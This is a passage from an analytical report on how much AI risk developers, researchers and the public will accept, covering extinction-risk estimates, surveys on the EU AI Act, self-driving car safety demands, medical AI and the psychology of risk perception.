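Aaronson later explained, in *On being wrong about AI* (December 2023), that his 2% estimate covered only the classic scenario in which a superintelligent machine wipes out humanity in pursuit of some goal of its own, such as making paperclips. He put a much higher probability on a catastrophe that involves AI in some way, for instance through a nuclear war or a pandemic. He also joked that he had reached his estimate by taking the geometric mean of 50%, which his most worried friends might consider sane, and 0.1%, which might satisfy everyone else. That mean is about 2.2%.

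People who disagree with Aaronson about AI may tolerate a similar level of risk and differ mostly in how likely they think catastrophe is. One of the first readers to comment on the February post argued that nobody could reasonably put the chance of doom below about 30%. At 30%, Aaronson would have to oppose the technology under his own 2% limit. Soares and his co-author consider a 5% chance of killing everyone far more than enough to justify shutting down the whole field, so their limit is well below 5%, but it could be 2%, like Aaronson's, or a thousandth of that.

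Other statements about how much risk is acceptable give no number. In the ethics chapter of a report on the future of AI research, AAAI (2025) calls it morally wrong to build AI "that has a significant chance of wiping out humanity". Few people would object, because each reader can decide what counts as significant.

The society also surveyed 475 people for the report. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that 77% gave priority to designing systems with "an acceptable risk-benefit profile". The other 23% preferred to directly pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that can match humans at most kinds of thinking. The result shows that most respondents want some limit, but someone who would accept a 5% risk of extinction could have given the same answer as someone who would accept only one in a million.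 That answer also didn't commit anyone to stopping research. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 70% opposed a pause until safety mechanisms are in place, though 82% thought the public should control any AGI that private companies develop.

*Teun van der Weij's Shortform* notes that the sample was small and mostly academic, with only 19% from companies. Respondents could also choose which parts of the questionnaire to answer (only 31% answered the part on robots and other AI with a physical body), so the 77% may describe fewer than 475 people.

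### Researchers who worry about other things

O'Donovan and colleagues, at University College London, doubted that estimates of the probability of extinction reveal much about what researchers think. In the summer of 2024 they asked an open question instead: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Researchers around the world who had written AI papers returned 4,260 usable questionnaires, and 3,718 people answered this question. Only 3% named existential risk, fewer than named malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) or jobs (7%).

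In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam describes reading and sorting the answers by hand. She found about the same 3% in industry as in universities, and a slightly larger group worried about controlling advanced AI or aligning it with human values. Answers differed more by belief in AGI than by employer, with 5% of researchers who considered AGI inevitable worrying most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not.

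These answers do not contradict the 5% median from 2023. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. The question asked only for the greatest worry, so the 97% who named something else did not say that the risk of extinction was zero, or even small. Some of those who named malicious use may have been thinking of engineered viruses, which would count as catastrophic in the Delphi study. The survey also had a response rate of 7.6%, and the paper acknowledges that people who chose to answer are unlikely to represent the field perfectly.

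Another question in the survey shows the researchers' tolerance more clearly. Asked to weigh AI's benefits against its risks, 87% said the benefits were greater or the two were about equal, and 9% said the risks were greater. In a 2023 survey of the British public, the figures were 57% and 28%. Much of that difference may come from what people expect to gain. Fewer than 1% of the researchers thought AI could have no positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public. Someone who expects no benefit from a technology has no reason to accept any risk from it, so a researcher and a member of the public could apply the same standard and reach opposite conclusions.

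### Does continuing to build mean accepting the risk?

Few AI researchers or company leaders have stated how much risk they would accept, and their conduct alone doesn't show it. For Amodei's decision to keep building to show that he accepts the 25% risk he estimated, he would have to have meant the estimate and have the power to stop, the estimate would have to concern the systems that Anthropic is building now, and stopping would have to remove the risk.

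Suppose a company's leader puts the risk of catastrophe at 25% if the company continues its work. To infer from their conduct how much risk they accept, we also need to know what they think would happen if the company stopped.

| Leader's belief about what happens if the company stops | Risk if it stops | Risk the company adds | What carrying on shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else builds the technology | 0% | 25 points | The leader accepts at least 25% for the benefits |
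| Rivals build it almost as soon | 24% | 1 point | The leader accepts at least one extra point |
| Less careful rivals take the lead | 27% | −2 points | Nothing about the leader's tolerance |

Even when nobody else would build the technology, a leader's decision to keep building shows only the minimum risk they would accept. The same leader might have continued if they had put the risk at 40%. The decision shows even less about the risk tolerance of people with low estimates. LeCun, who puts the risk below 0.01%, would go on building whether he is far more cautious than Amodei or far less.

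The belief that rivals would take the place of a company that stopped has some support. Saeri and colleagues argue that a developer who slows down to invest in safety bears the full competitive disadvantage, while society as a whole gets the benefit. Their panel put the chance that racing between developers or countries leads to catastrophe by 2030 at 16.6%. This explains why stopping would hurt a company competitively, but it doesn't show that stopping would be useless.

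The belief can also be true for every company at once. If five companies are each right that their own exit would lower the risk by only one percentage point, each can carry on while accepting just that point, and the world still faces a 25% risk. A company may also have helped create the race it cites as its reason for continuing. Friends of Aaronson's asked how he could defend OpenAI after it had, in their view, teamed up with Microsoft to bait Google into competing. If they were right, the risk that OpenAI added includes part of the risk from Google's models.

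In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity's future, assuming that any change in pace affected all projects equally. Under that assumption, slowing down would not let rivals get ahead. About 35% chose slower progress, 27% the current speed and 38% faster progress. In the same survey, 58% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 5% or more. If those who answered the question about pace were typical of the sample, at least 23% of researchers both saw a risk of 5% or more and did not choose slower progress.

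That is some of the best evidence that many researchers accept a substantial risk for the sake of the benefits, since they could not have been thinking of rivals. But some may have thought that slowing down would not make AI safer, and few are likely to have run a frontier company. We would learn more by asking the same question of leaders who cite competition. A leader who would welcome a verified halt for everyone probably finds the present risk too high, while one who would oppose it has a reason other than competition to continue.

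The argument that taking part makes AI safer is more convincing for some jobs than for others. Aaronson worked at OpenAI on safety measures such as watermarking, which makes AI-written text detectable. When he asked friends who thought the company was endangering the world whether he should stop, they urged him to continue. His employment is therefore not evidence of how much risk he or they would accept. But safety work reduces risk only if the company uses it, and OpenAI had not yet deployed his watermarking scheme when he wrote about it in February 2023. An executive who approves a larger model adds to the danger more directly than someone who studies how to contain it, and so would need a stronger reason to believe that taking part lowers the total risk.

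Some estimates concern systems that do not exist yet. Legg's estimate covered the year after AI reaches human level, and Christiano's 2023 figures covered the decade after AI makes human labour obsolete. A leader could hold either view and still release a chatbot in good conscience, intending to stop before reaching a dangerous model. Company safety frameworks similarly require stronger safeguards as models become more capable. Aaronson argued in 2023 that ChatGPT had killed nobody as far as he knew, and that "we should hold our fire" until people learned more.

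This defence is weaker now that Christiano expects a meaningful risk in the very near term. It also assumes that a company can tell in advance which model will be dangerous, and that it will be willing to stop after years of investment. Each release brings in money and experience for the next, so a leader who expects to go on to build the dangerous system cannot treat today's release as a separate decision with almost no risk.

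A stated probability may also be insincere. In its ethics chapter, AAAI mentions the suspicion that companies emphasise extreme outcomes to make their work seem more important and to distract from harms they are already causing. It also questions whether a company benefits from telling people that its technology could end humanity. If a leader exaggerates the danger, their real estimate is lower, and so is the risk they accept by continuing the work.

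### What company staff would accept

A leader's estimate and a company's conduct may not reflect the views of the people who work there. In October 2025, two current employees of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a call to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Current and former employees of those two companies and Google DeepMind had asked AI companies in an earlier letter to be more open about the risks. Other employees are comfortable with the direction of their companies. Aaronson wrote in 2023 that he had discussed shutting down AI development with some of his OpenAI colleagues, and that all of them disagreed with the idea, though none called it paranoid or silly. Neither the people who signed the letters nor the colleagues Aaronson spoke to are a representative sample of employees.

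None of the surveys discussed here reports separately how much risk the staff of frontier companies would accept. The University College London survey finds that researchers in firms are more likely than those in academia to think the public worries too much about AI. But "firms" includes far more than the frontier companies, and this view could just as easily come from thinking the risk is low as from being willing to accept a high risk. For *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance*, 51 experts from AGI companies, universities and civil society rated 50 statements about what the companies should do. Almost all (98%) agreed that companies should assess risks before deployment and test for dangerous capabilities. This doesn't show how much risk they would accept, because someone willing to release a model with a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe could still want the company to assess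 the risk first.

A more useful survey would ask staff for the highest probability of a defined disaster, such as a billion deaths within ten years, at which their company should still release its next model. It would ask this once assuming that rivals continue and once assuming that they stop, and it would report executives' answers separately. The size of the gap between developers' and the public's risk tolerance will remain unknown until such answers can be compared with the public's. Developers might accept far more risk than the public because they expect far greater benefits from AI. Or they might accept no more risk than the public but keep building because they think the risk is smaller or that their leaving would make it worse.

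## Everyday AI risks: what users and experts judge safe enough

An everyday risk is the risk of limited harm from ordinary AI use, such as a car crash, a wrong diagnosis or an unfair decision. Researchers can ask about these risks more precisely than about catastrophe, because people know what a car crash is and governments record crash deaths. For self-driving cars, researchers have quantified how safe people require them to be. For most other uses, people have said only how risky they find AI and whether they want rules for it.

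### Forty-eight systems and the EU's three tiers

The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems by what people use them for. It bans those whose risk lawmakers consider unacceptable, such as systems that infer students' emotions in class. High-risk systems, such as those that grade exams or evaluate job applicants, must meet mandatory requirements on matters like data quality, accuracy and human oversight. Everything else counts as minimal risk, and developers may follow the requirements voluntarily. (General-purpose models have separate rules.)

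*Do Citizens Agree with the EU AI Act?* (Lima, Gasiola and colleagues, 2026) examined whether laypeople would sort AI systems as the Act does. The analysis covers 1,413 of the study's 1,421 participants, who came from online panels in Germany, France, Spain and the United States. Each participant read one-line descriptions of four systems picked at random from a list of 48. The Act treats 12 of the 48 as minimal risk and 26 as high risk, and bans the other ten.

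Participants rated the risk each system posed to 13 things that the Act or other EU law protects, including health, personal data, fair trials and democracy. The scale ran from 0 (no risk at all) through 3 (moderate) to 6 (extreme). Participants then said whether each system should be banned, regulated in some way or left unregulated.

Participants saw moderate risk in nearly every area, with average ratings ranging from 2.6 for the environment to 3.8 for personal data. Lima and colleagues estimate that if participants had agreed with the Act, the banned systems would have scored about 6 and the minimal-risk systems between 0 and 2. But across all 13 items, the largest difference between the averages for these two tiers was 0.67 points, for personal liberty.

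The views on regulation were just as uniform. The regression estimates imply roughly these shares:

| Tier under the AI Act | Ban | Regulate in some way | Leave unregulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal risk | 9% | 81% | 11% |
| High risk | 14% | 80% | 6% |
| Unacceptable risk (banned) | 18% | 77% | 5% |

Support for a ban reached about one in four for some of the systems that the Act prohibits. One of these alters a person's face in a political video to influence voters, and another infers people's politics from their appearance and behaviour to target advertising. Roughly nine in ten answers favoured regulating or banning systems in the minimal-risk tier, such as music recommenders and tools that summarise books. Answers differed little between the four countries.

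"Regulated in some way" could mean anything from a warning label to a licence, so choosing it for a music recommender doesn't necessarily mean that a person can barely tolerate one. It was also the middle option, which may have raised its share, as in the polls that Roser compared. Each participant gave 52 risk ratings, and anyone who got tired and clicked near the centre would have produced the same flat pattern. Lima and colleagues also suspect that their short descriptions left participants to imagine too much. For example, an AI that replies to emails without human intervention might send holiday notices or turn down insurance claims. Support for bans may have been low for a similar reason, since the researchers described the prohibited systems neutrally to avoid pushing people towards a ban.

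Even so, many participants may have wanted a deployment threshold for every system. Lima and colleagues point out that someone who prefers regulation to a ban may still want to keep any system that fails minimum standards off the market. EU data-protection law works somewhat like this, giving duties to everyone who processes personal data and requiring stronger measures for riskier processing. The survey doesn't show how strict the standards for AI should be. Participants' ratings of ten of the Act's requirements ranged from 4.05 out of 6 for human oversight to 4.58 for accuracy and safety, with little difference between the tiers.

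In an earlier consultation, which the European Commission ran in 2020 before drafting the Act, citizens were also less willing than businesses to limit the rules to high-risk systems. According to Lima and colleagues, 55% of industry and business respondents agreed that mandatory requirements should apply only to high-risk AI, compared with 39% of citizens. Businesses would have to pay for broader rules, so it is unsurprising that more of them agreed. But only 406 citizens responded, and they were volunteers, who probably cared more about technology policy than most people do. Some questions presented the Commission's approach as the only option, which may have raised agreement in both groups. Citizens who disagreed could have wanted rules for all AI or for none.

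### Where experts and the public disagree

McClain, Kennedy and colleagues asked 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts the same questions in 2024 for Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Pew drew the public sample from a panel it recruits through random home addresses. The experts were authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences, and their answers represent only those who replied.

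Experts and the public disagreed most about work. Among the experts, 73% expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 23% of the public. For medical care, the figures were 84% and 44%. When Pew asked about AI as it was in 2024, 51% of experts and 19% of the public thought it would drive people around better than professional drivers. The share of the public who thought AI would do better than the people whose job it is ranged from 10% for parole decisions to 26% for medical diagnosis.

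The two groups shared several concerns. In each, 55% were extremely or very concerned about bias, and about two-thirds or more were that concerned about inaccurate information. Majorities of both worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than that it would regulate too much. Most of the experts evidently thought AI needed oversight even if it brought large benefits. Among experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those in business.

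These answers are mostly risk estimates and forecasts of benefits. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to measuring tolerance, because it estimates how heavily each group weighs risk against benefit. It surveyed 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts, most of them in Germany. Each person rated 15 of 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 (low risk, or useless) to +100 (high risk, or useful).

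| In ten years, AI … | Risk: experts | Risk: public | Benefit: experts | Benefit: public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| drives cars independently | −11 | 36 | 55 | 22 |
| takes off, flies and lands aircraft | −13 | 37 | 49 | 14 |
| carries out medical diagnoses | 5 | 21 | 54 | 32 |
| decides on medical treatments | 13 | 46 | 55 | 6 |
| decides on hiring, promotion and dismissal | 56 | 58 | −2 | −30 |
| Average of all 71 statements | 19 | 35 | 15 | −5 |

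The two groups differ widely on cars and aircraft, but on hiring they see the same risk and neither sees much benefit. Each expert rated only 15 statements, so each expert score is based on about 25 people, and a difference of 10 or 20 points could easily be chance. The 47-point difference on the risk of self-driving cars is too large to dismiss as chance.

Brauner and colleagues then predicted each person's overall opinion of AI from the risks and benefits they saw in it. Benefits counted about twice as much as risks among the public (coefficients of 0.70 and −0.36) and about three times as much among the experts (0.62 and −0.20). A new feature that made a product seem riskier would therefore leave the public's opinion unchanged if it added roughly half as much perceived benefit as perceived risk, and the experts' opinion unchanged if it added less than a third as much.

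The apparent gap in risk tolerance between academics and laypeople depends on the method. When the researchers instead compared the average scores of the 71 statements, both groups gave risk almost the same weight (−0.48 for experts and −0.50 for the public), and experts gave benefits slightly more weight than the public did. The evidence that experts see less risk and more benefit is therefore stronger than the evidence that they mind risk less.

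### How much safer a self-driving car has to be

The International Social Survey Programme asked adults in 29 countries how comfortable they would be in a self-driving car, on a scale from 0 to 10. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) reports that 57% chose 3 or lower. People in Japan and South Korea were more comfortable than most, and people in the Philippines were the least comfortable. But differences between countries account for only 5% to 7% of the variation in attitudes, and the rest is between people in the same country. The question didn't give an accident rate, so respondents had to imagine how safe the car was.

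South Koreans are relatively comfortable with self-driving cars but still want them to be much safer than human drivers. In *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, Liu, Wang and Vincent worked out how much safer without asking anyone to name a figure. Interviewers approached people in public places in South Korea and China, and 1,048 gave usable answers. About half, chosen at random, answered questions about ordinary cars, and the rest answered the same questions about self-driving cars.

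Participants first read statistics on road deaths and injuries. They then rated a series of accident rates, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people, as never acceptable, hard to accept, easy to accept or fully acceptable. Liu and colleagues calculated the share of people who found each rate easy to accept or fully acceptable, and fitted curves to the results. They used the curves to estimate the death rate that a given share of participants, such as half, would accept from each kind of car. The ratio of the two rates is the demanded multiple.

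| Road deaths per million people per year | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|
| Half accept this from human-driven cars | 10 | 2.1 |
| Half accept this from self-driving cars | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| Actual rate at the time | 85 | 188 |

At the halfway point, the multiple was a little over four in both countries. Averaged over acceptance shares from 30% to 80%, it was 5.5 in South Korea and 4.7 in China. People were less demanding about lesser harms. For injuries, the multiple was 4.0 in South Korea and 2.4 in China, and for property damage it was 3.5 in both.

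Participants did not accept the existing danger of human driving, a fact missing from the headline that self-driving cars must be "four to five times as safe". In *Risks of the New Ride*, the security association ASIS divided the world's actual death rate by the multiple from the earlier Chinese result, which gave an acceptable rate of about three to five deaths per 100,000, or 30 to 50 per million. Half of the South Koreans would have accepted no more than 2.2 per million. Based on participants' answers, self-driving cars would have to be 38 times as safe as actual roads in South Korea and 376 times as safe in China.

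Liu and colleagues explain that people tolerate more danger on the roads than they call acceptable because they need to travel. Stated and revealed preferences here imply very different limits. A regulator who went by the risk people already tolerate might only require self-driving cars to be as safe as human drivers. One who went by the ratio would require them to be four or five times as safe, and one who took the stated death rates literally would keep them off the road for a very long time.

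People may demand more safety from self-driving cars than from human drivers partly because they trust the cars less. In a second study by Liu and colleagues, 292 Chinese students imagined a taxi ride with either a human driver or a self-driving car, each as safe as the average human driver. The students who imagined the self-driving car were less willing to accept the risk. Lower trust, rather than fear or dread, accounted for the difference, though in a later study both trust and fear affected whether people were willing to ride. Some of the students may not have believed that the car was as safe as the text said. In that case, part of the extra safety people demand reflects a higher estimate of the risk rather than a lower tolerance for it, and a good safety record could reduce that demand. Loss of control and novelty may also contribute. Most drivers also think they drive better than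 average, so a car that matches the average driver seems less safe to them than their own driving.

Uncertainty is another reason to demand more safety. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that self-driving cars should be about ten times as safe as the average human driver because the methods for checking their safety are imperfect, as Science News reports in *When it comes to self-driving cars, what’s safe enough?* The factor of ten is a margin for error, so someone could agree with him and still accept a car that was certain to be only slightly safer than a human driver.

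Showing that self-driving cars are at least as safe as human drivers can take hundreds of millions of miles of driving. Suppose human drivers cause one death per 100 million miles, close to the American rate. If a self-driving fleet were equally dangerous, the probability that it would drive m hundred million miles without a death would be e^(−m). This falls to 5% when m is 3, so the company would need about 300 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars are no worse than people. To show that they are five times as safe, it would need 1.5 billion. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 50,000 miles a year would take six years to cover the first distance and 30 to cover the second. Crashes that cause only injuries are much more common, so a company can show far sooner that its cars have fewer of them.

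### What waiting costs in lives

A strict safety standard prevents deaths in self-driving cars, but it also delays their use, and human drivers keep killing people in the meantime. Liu and colleagues cite the policy researchers Kalra and Groves, who argued for allowing self-driving cars that are only slightly safer than the average driver. They reasoned that more time on the road would improve the cars and save more lives in the long run.

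South Korea, for example, had 85 road deaths per million people, or about 4,300 a year. Suppose self-driving cars are twice as safe as human drivers now and will be five times as safe in ten years, whatever the country decides. Suppose also that if South Korea allows them now, they take over another 5% of all driving each year. Over the decade, they would replace 2.75 years' worth of the nation's driving, in which human drivers would have killed about 11,800 people. The self-driving cars would kill about 5,900. Waiting until the cars are five times as safe would therefore result in about 5,900 more deaths over those ten years.

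It would lose far more lives afterwards, because it would start the changeover ten years late. If the cars then take over driving at the same pace, the late start leads to another 25,000 deaths before the country catches up two decades later. The total is about 31,000, more than seven years of road deaths at the old rate. This is probably too high, since road deaths may fall for other reasons and people might switch faster to a car that was already five times as safe. On the other hand, the example leaves out any improvement in the cars that would come from releasing them early.

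The main objection is that early release could backfire. Liu and colleagues warn that cars allowed on the road under a lenient standard would still cause many accidents, and that the public might overreact and refuse to use them. The families of the 5,900 people killed would know that the cars were to blame, but nobody could identify the 5,900 people the cars had saved.

The same figures can be used to estimate how long a backlash would have to last to cancel out the benefit of early release. Once cars are five times as safe, each year of delay in the whole changeover means about 3,400 more deaths. Suppose public anger drove all self-driving cars off the road at the end of the decade, and the country had to start again from nothing. Early release would still have saved more lives than waiting, unless the ban lasted longer than about a year and eight months. The case for a lenient standard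 therefore depends less on the cars' exact safety than on how people react to the first few thousand deaths.

The gain from the lenient policy is easier to lose if the cars are only slightly safer than human drivers. If they were 10% safer throughout the decade, they would save about 1,100 lives and kill about 10,700 people. A four-month ban would then be enough to cancel the gain.

### Diagnosis, treatment and surgery

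A diagnostic system can miss a disease or raise a false alarm, so a single multiple would not capture what patients want from medical AI. Suppose 1,000 women are screened for breast cancer and ten have it. If radiologists find eight of the cancers and call back 40 healthy women for further tests, while an AI finds nine and calls back 80, the AI misses half as many cancers but raises twice as many false alarms. Whether it is safe enough depends on whether finding one more cancer is worth 40 more needless call-backs. A patient, a radiologist with a long waiting list and the company that sells the AI could easily disagree about that, even if all three accepted the figures.

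Researchers could measure these limits much as Liu and colleagues did for cars, by asking some patients about a clinician's errors and others about an AI's. The surveys by Pew and by Brauner and colleagues did not ask about error rates, so they show only how people feel about medical AI in general.

The German ratings suggest that the public's tolerance depends on who makes the final decision. When the statement changes from AI that diagnoses to AI that decides on treatment, the public's risk score rises from 21 to 46 and its benefit score drops from 32 to 6. The experts' scores hardly change. A doctor can check a diagnosis before acting on it, whereas an AI that decides on treatment seems to leave the doctor out. If that is what worries people, they might accept a higher error rate from an AI that advises a doctor than from one that replaces the doctor. A lower error rate alone might not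 persuade them to accept the replacement.

About half of the adults in the 29-country survey were similarly uncomfortable with having a robot operate on them, according to Bautista and colleagues. Americans were close to the average on this question but more uncomfortable than average about driverless cars. Surgeons already operate with robotic arms they control, so some respondents may have pictured one of these and others a machine working alone.

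### Counting and correcting the harm

In the German survey, the public saw more everyday and catastrophic risk from AI than the experts did. On a scale from −100 to +100, the public gave an average score of −20 to the likelihood that AI would destroy humanity within ten years, while the experts gave −76. The public also saw more risk in AI's use in cars and diagnoses. In both cases the experts also expected more from AI, which makes it hard to see any difference in how much risk the two groups would tolerate.

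The two kinds of risk differ in how quickly people discover a mistake. A city can allow 100 self-driving taxis, count the crashes and withdraw the permits if there are too many. After a crash, engineers can look for the fault and correct it in every car. The first limit doesn't have to be right, because regulators can tighten or relax it as they collect crash data, and people who disagreed about the risk at the start can use the same data to settle the argument.

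Some everyday harms are much harder to count. A job applicant whom an AI unfairly rejects usually cannot tell that it treated others better, and an investigator might have to compare thousands of decisions to find the pattern. Personal data, which Lima's participants thought most at risk, is hard to take back once it has leaked. Self-driving cars that run the same software can also fail together, since one faulty update could reach a whole fleet overnight.

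The South Korean answers give a rough idea of what an everyday limit would imply if people applied it to extinction, which is irreversible. Half of the respondents would accept a yearly risk of 2.2 in a million from self-driving cars, which adds up to about one in 6,000 over 75 years. That is more than a hundred times as lenient as the limit of one in 700,000 that follows from the aviation benchmark, but the median AI researcher's estimate of 5% is still 300 times as high as one in 6,000.

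## Familiarity, dread and knowledge as causes of the difference

Many people drive every day without worrying but oppose nuclear power, although cars kill far more people. Researchers have tried to explain such judgments since the late 1960s. If their explanations apply to AI, the public may accept less risk than developers do because AI is newer to them, because they dread it more, or because nobody asked them before exposing them to it.

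### Chosen and imposed risks

In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr tried to estimate how much risk people accept by looking at what they already do. He compared the death rates of activities such as skiing, driving and generating electricity with estimates of their benefits in dollars. He concluded that, for a similar benefit, the public accepts roughly 1,000 times as much risk from an activity people choose as from one that others impose on them.

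By that ratio, someone who would accept a 1% risk of their own choosing would accept a risk of only one in 100,000 from a danger imposed on them. An engineer who joins a frontier AI company has chosen to live with the danger of its models, unlike a farmer who never uses AI. The two could set very different limits even if they agreed on the odds and the benefits. But the engineer's work also endangers the farmer, so an engineer who took Starr's distinction seriously would have to hold that work to the farmer's limit.

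Starr relied on revealed preference, but in 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and their colleagues asked people directly in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* Their 76 participants, from the League of Women Voters in Oregon, judged 30 activities and technologies, from vaccinations to handguns. They wanted the activity to be safer in half of their judgments and found its present risk acceptable in only 40%. *What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) repeated the study in 2013 with 75 American adults, who found the present risk acceptable in 66% of their judgments. Some of the activities had become safer in the meantime, and the two samples were very different, so the rise doesn't prove that people have become more tolerant of risk.

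### Dread and the unknown

Participants in both studies also rated each activity from 1 to 7 on nine scales. Six scales covered how voluntary the risk was, how soon the harm would follow, how well the people exposed understood the risk, how well scientists understood it, how far skill or care could prevent harm, and how new the risk was. The other three covered whether the risk killed people one at a time or in large numbers, whether people dreaded it, and how likely an accident was to be fatal.

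Many of the ratings were strongly correlated. Activities that could kill many people at once, for example, also tended to score high on dread. The researchers used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying dimensions that explain correlated ratings, and found two. "Dread risk" covers hazards that seem catastrophic, fatal and, in the newer data, uncontrollable. "Unknown risk" covers hazards that are new, slow to show their effects and hard to understand. In 2013 these two dimensions accounted for 84% of the variation in the nine scales.

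Slovic argued in a 1987 article in *Science* that dread matters most for regulation. The higher a hazard scores on dread, the riskier people think it is and the more strictly they want the government to regulate it.

The 2013 results support the link between dread and perceived risk, but not the link with regulation. Participants read that an unacceptable risk calls for serious action such as legislation, then said how many times safer each activity would have to be to be acceptable. In 1978 participants tended to want larger reductions in the risks they rated higher, with correlations of 0.75 and 0.66 in two groups. In 2013 the correlations were 0.25 and 0.19, too small to distinguish from chance. Participants rated handguns the riskiest of the 30 items but on average wanted almost no reduction, while one group wanted skiing to be 12 times safer. That group had only 33 members, and the questionnaire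 took about 90 minutes, so a few careless answers may have distorted the averages.

Commercial flying had the second-highest dread score in 2013, but participants thought it could be roughly 1.3 to 1.4 times as risky and still be acceptable. So people can dread a technology and still think it safe enough, perhaps because they trust how governments regulate it.

Unfamiliarity also does not always make a hazard seem worse. In the 2013 data, participants gave higher risk ratings to hazards they thought were better understood, such as smoking and handguns. But they thought scientists understood all 30 hazards fairly well, so the result may not apply to a hazard that scientists still argue about.

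### Where AI falls on the scales

An AI catastrophe and an everyday chatbot would get very different ratings. In the table below, the numbers for nuclear power and contraceptives are average ratings from Fox-Glassman and Weber. The AI columns are rough estimates, not survey results.

| Scale, from 1 to 7 | Nuclear power | Contraceptives | AI catastrophe | Everyday chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary to involuntary | 5.1 | 1.9 | Involuntary | Voluntary, unless an employer requires it |
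| Immediate to delayed | 4.4 | 5.3 | Disputed | Often delayed, as with lost skills |
| Known to unknown, for those exposed | 3.6 | 4.0 | Unknown | Partly known |
| Known to unknown, for science | 2.5 | 2.7 | Largely unknown | Partly known |
| Uncontrollable to controllable | 2.2 | 4.9 | Uncontrollable for most people | Fairly controllable |
| New to old | 3.7 | 4.4 | New | New |
| Kills one at a time to many at once | 6.0 | 2.3 | Many at once | One at a time, if at all |
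| Common to dreaded | 5.3 | 2.3 | Uncertain | Common |
| Certain not to be fatal to certain to be fatal | 5.7 | 2.8 | Fatal for many | Rarely fatal |

The risk of an AI catastrophe resembles that of nuclear power, except that scientists understand it much less well. The risk from a chatbot is more like that of contraceptives, which people choose for themselves and whose side effects may take years to appear. Two people who would agree about each risk may therefore answer a question about "AI" in general differently if one is thinking of a chatbot and the other of extinction.

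Dread is the hardest rating to predict. The scale measures a gut reaction, and people may feel little dread even if they believe AI could kill everyone. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested campaign messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group, while messages about jobs and children worked best. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death and struggle to relate to a danger nobody has experienced.

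The scales are also limited as an explanation of the tolerance gap because they compare technologies, not groups of people. In *Rating the Risks*, a follow-up from 1979, experts and three groups of laypeople gave similar ratings on the nine scales. For example, they all rated nuclear power as new, involuntary and potentially catastrophic. But when they judged how risky each technology was, the experts' answers closely matched annual deaths, while the laypeople's matched dread and lethality. Developers and the public might likewise agree on every row of the table but disagree about how much each row matters. AI experts can't base their judgments on annual deaths, though, because there are no recorded deaths from an AI catastrophe.

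Some of what looks like dread may be a higher estimate of the risk. Almost 40% of the laypeople expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power in a disastrous year. An official reactor safety study had estimated 3,300 immediate deaths from the worst credible accident. Someone who expects a much larger disaster can demand more safety without being less tolerant of risk.

### Whether using AI makes people more tolerant

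Fox-Glassman and Weber describe a simple model that separates these possibilities. A person's willingness to take a risk is

willingness = B − b × R

where B is the benefit they see, R is the risk they see and b is how heavily they weigh risk. They go ahead if the result is above zero, so the highest risk they will accept is B / b. Suppose an office worker gives AI a benefit of 20 and has a b of 2. She accepts a risk of up to 10. If a month with a chatbot raises the benefit to 30, her limit rises to 15, although her attitude to risk is the same as before. If the month only convinces her that AI is safer than she thought, R falls and her limit stays at 10.

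People who see more risk in AI often see less benefit. In the German survey by Brauner and colleagues, the correlation between perceived risk and benefit was −0.64 among the public and −0.30 among experts. Many laypeople may judge both from one overall feeling about AI. If using AI improved that feeling, they would see less risk and also tolerate more of it.

Nuclear power shows that familiarity can have little effect on the demand for safety. In 1978 it stood out from the other technologies on both dimensions. By 2013 it ranked only tenth of 30 on unknown risk, but participants still rated it second only to handguns for overall risk and wanted it to be about two and a half times safer. But most of them had presumably only heard about nuclear power, whereas people use AI themselves.

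A survey that finds less concern among AI users does not show that using AI reduces concern. If 400 of 500 relaxed people use AI, but only 100 of 500 worried people do, then 20% of users are worried, compared with 80% of non-users. That difference of 60 percentage points would exist even if using AI had changed nobody's mind.

Several 2026 studies avoided this problem by following the same people over time. In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants found a chatbot more competent and useful with each session and felt closer to it. By the formula above, the extra usefulness should raise their tolerance for risk. In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026), 114 people grew more dependent on AI over more than a year. On a five-point scale, their negative attitudes towards it fell from 3.45 to 3.17 and their positive ones from 3.84 to 3.65. This is some evidence that familiarity reduces worry,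 but it also seems to reduce enthusiasm, and people who see less benefit have less reason to accept a risk.

Other studies found that using AI changed which risks people worried about. *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (2026) covers a trial of the assistant Copilot at a state transportation department. Afterwards, fewer employees worried about accuracy and privacy, but more worried about job skills. Among those whose opinion of the tool had held steady or improved, the share worried about job skills rose from 20% to 43%, and it rose further among those whose opinion had worsened. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), participants came to see AI as more reliable but less safe with their data. Their views on acceptable use also fluctuated, with the share who called using AI for an academic thesis "cheating" falling from 67%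 to 39% and then rising to 70%.

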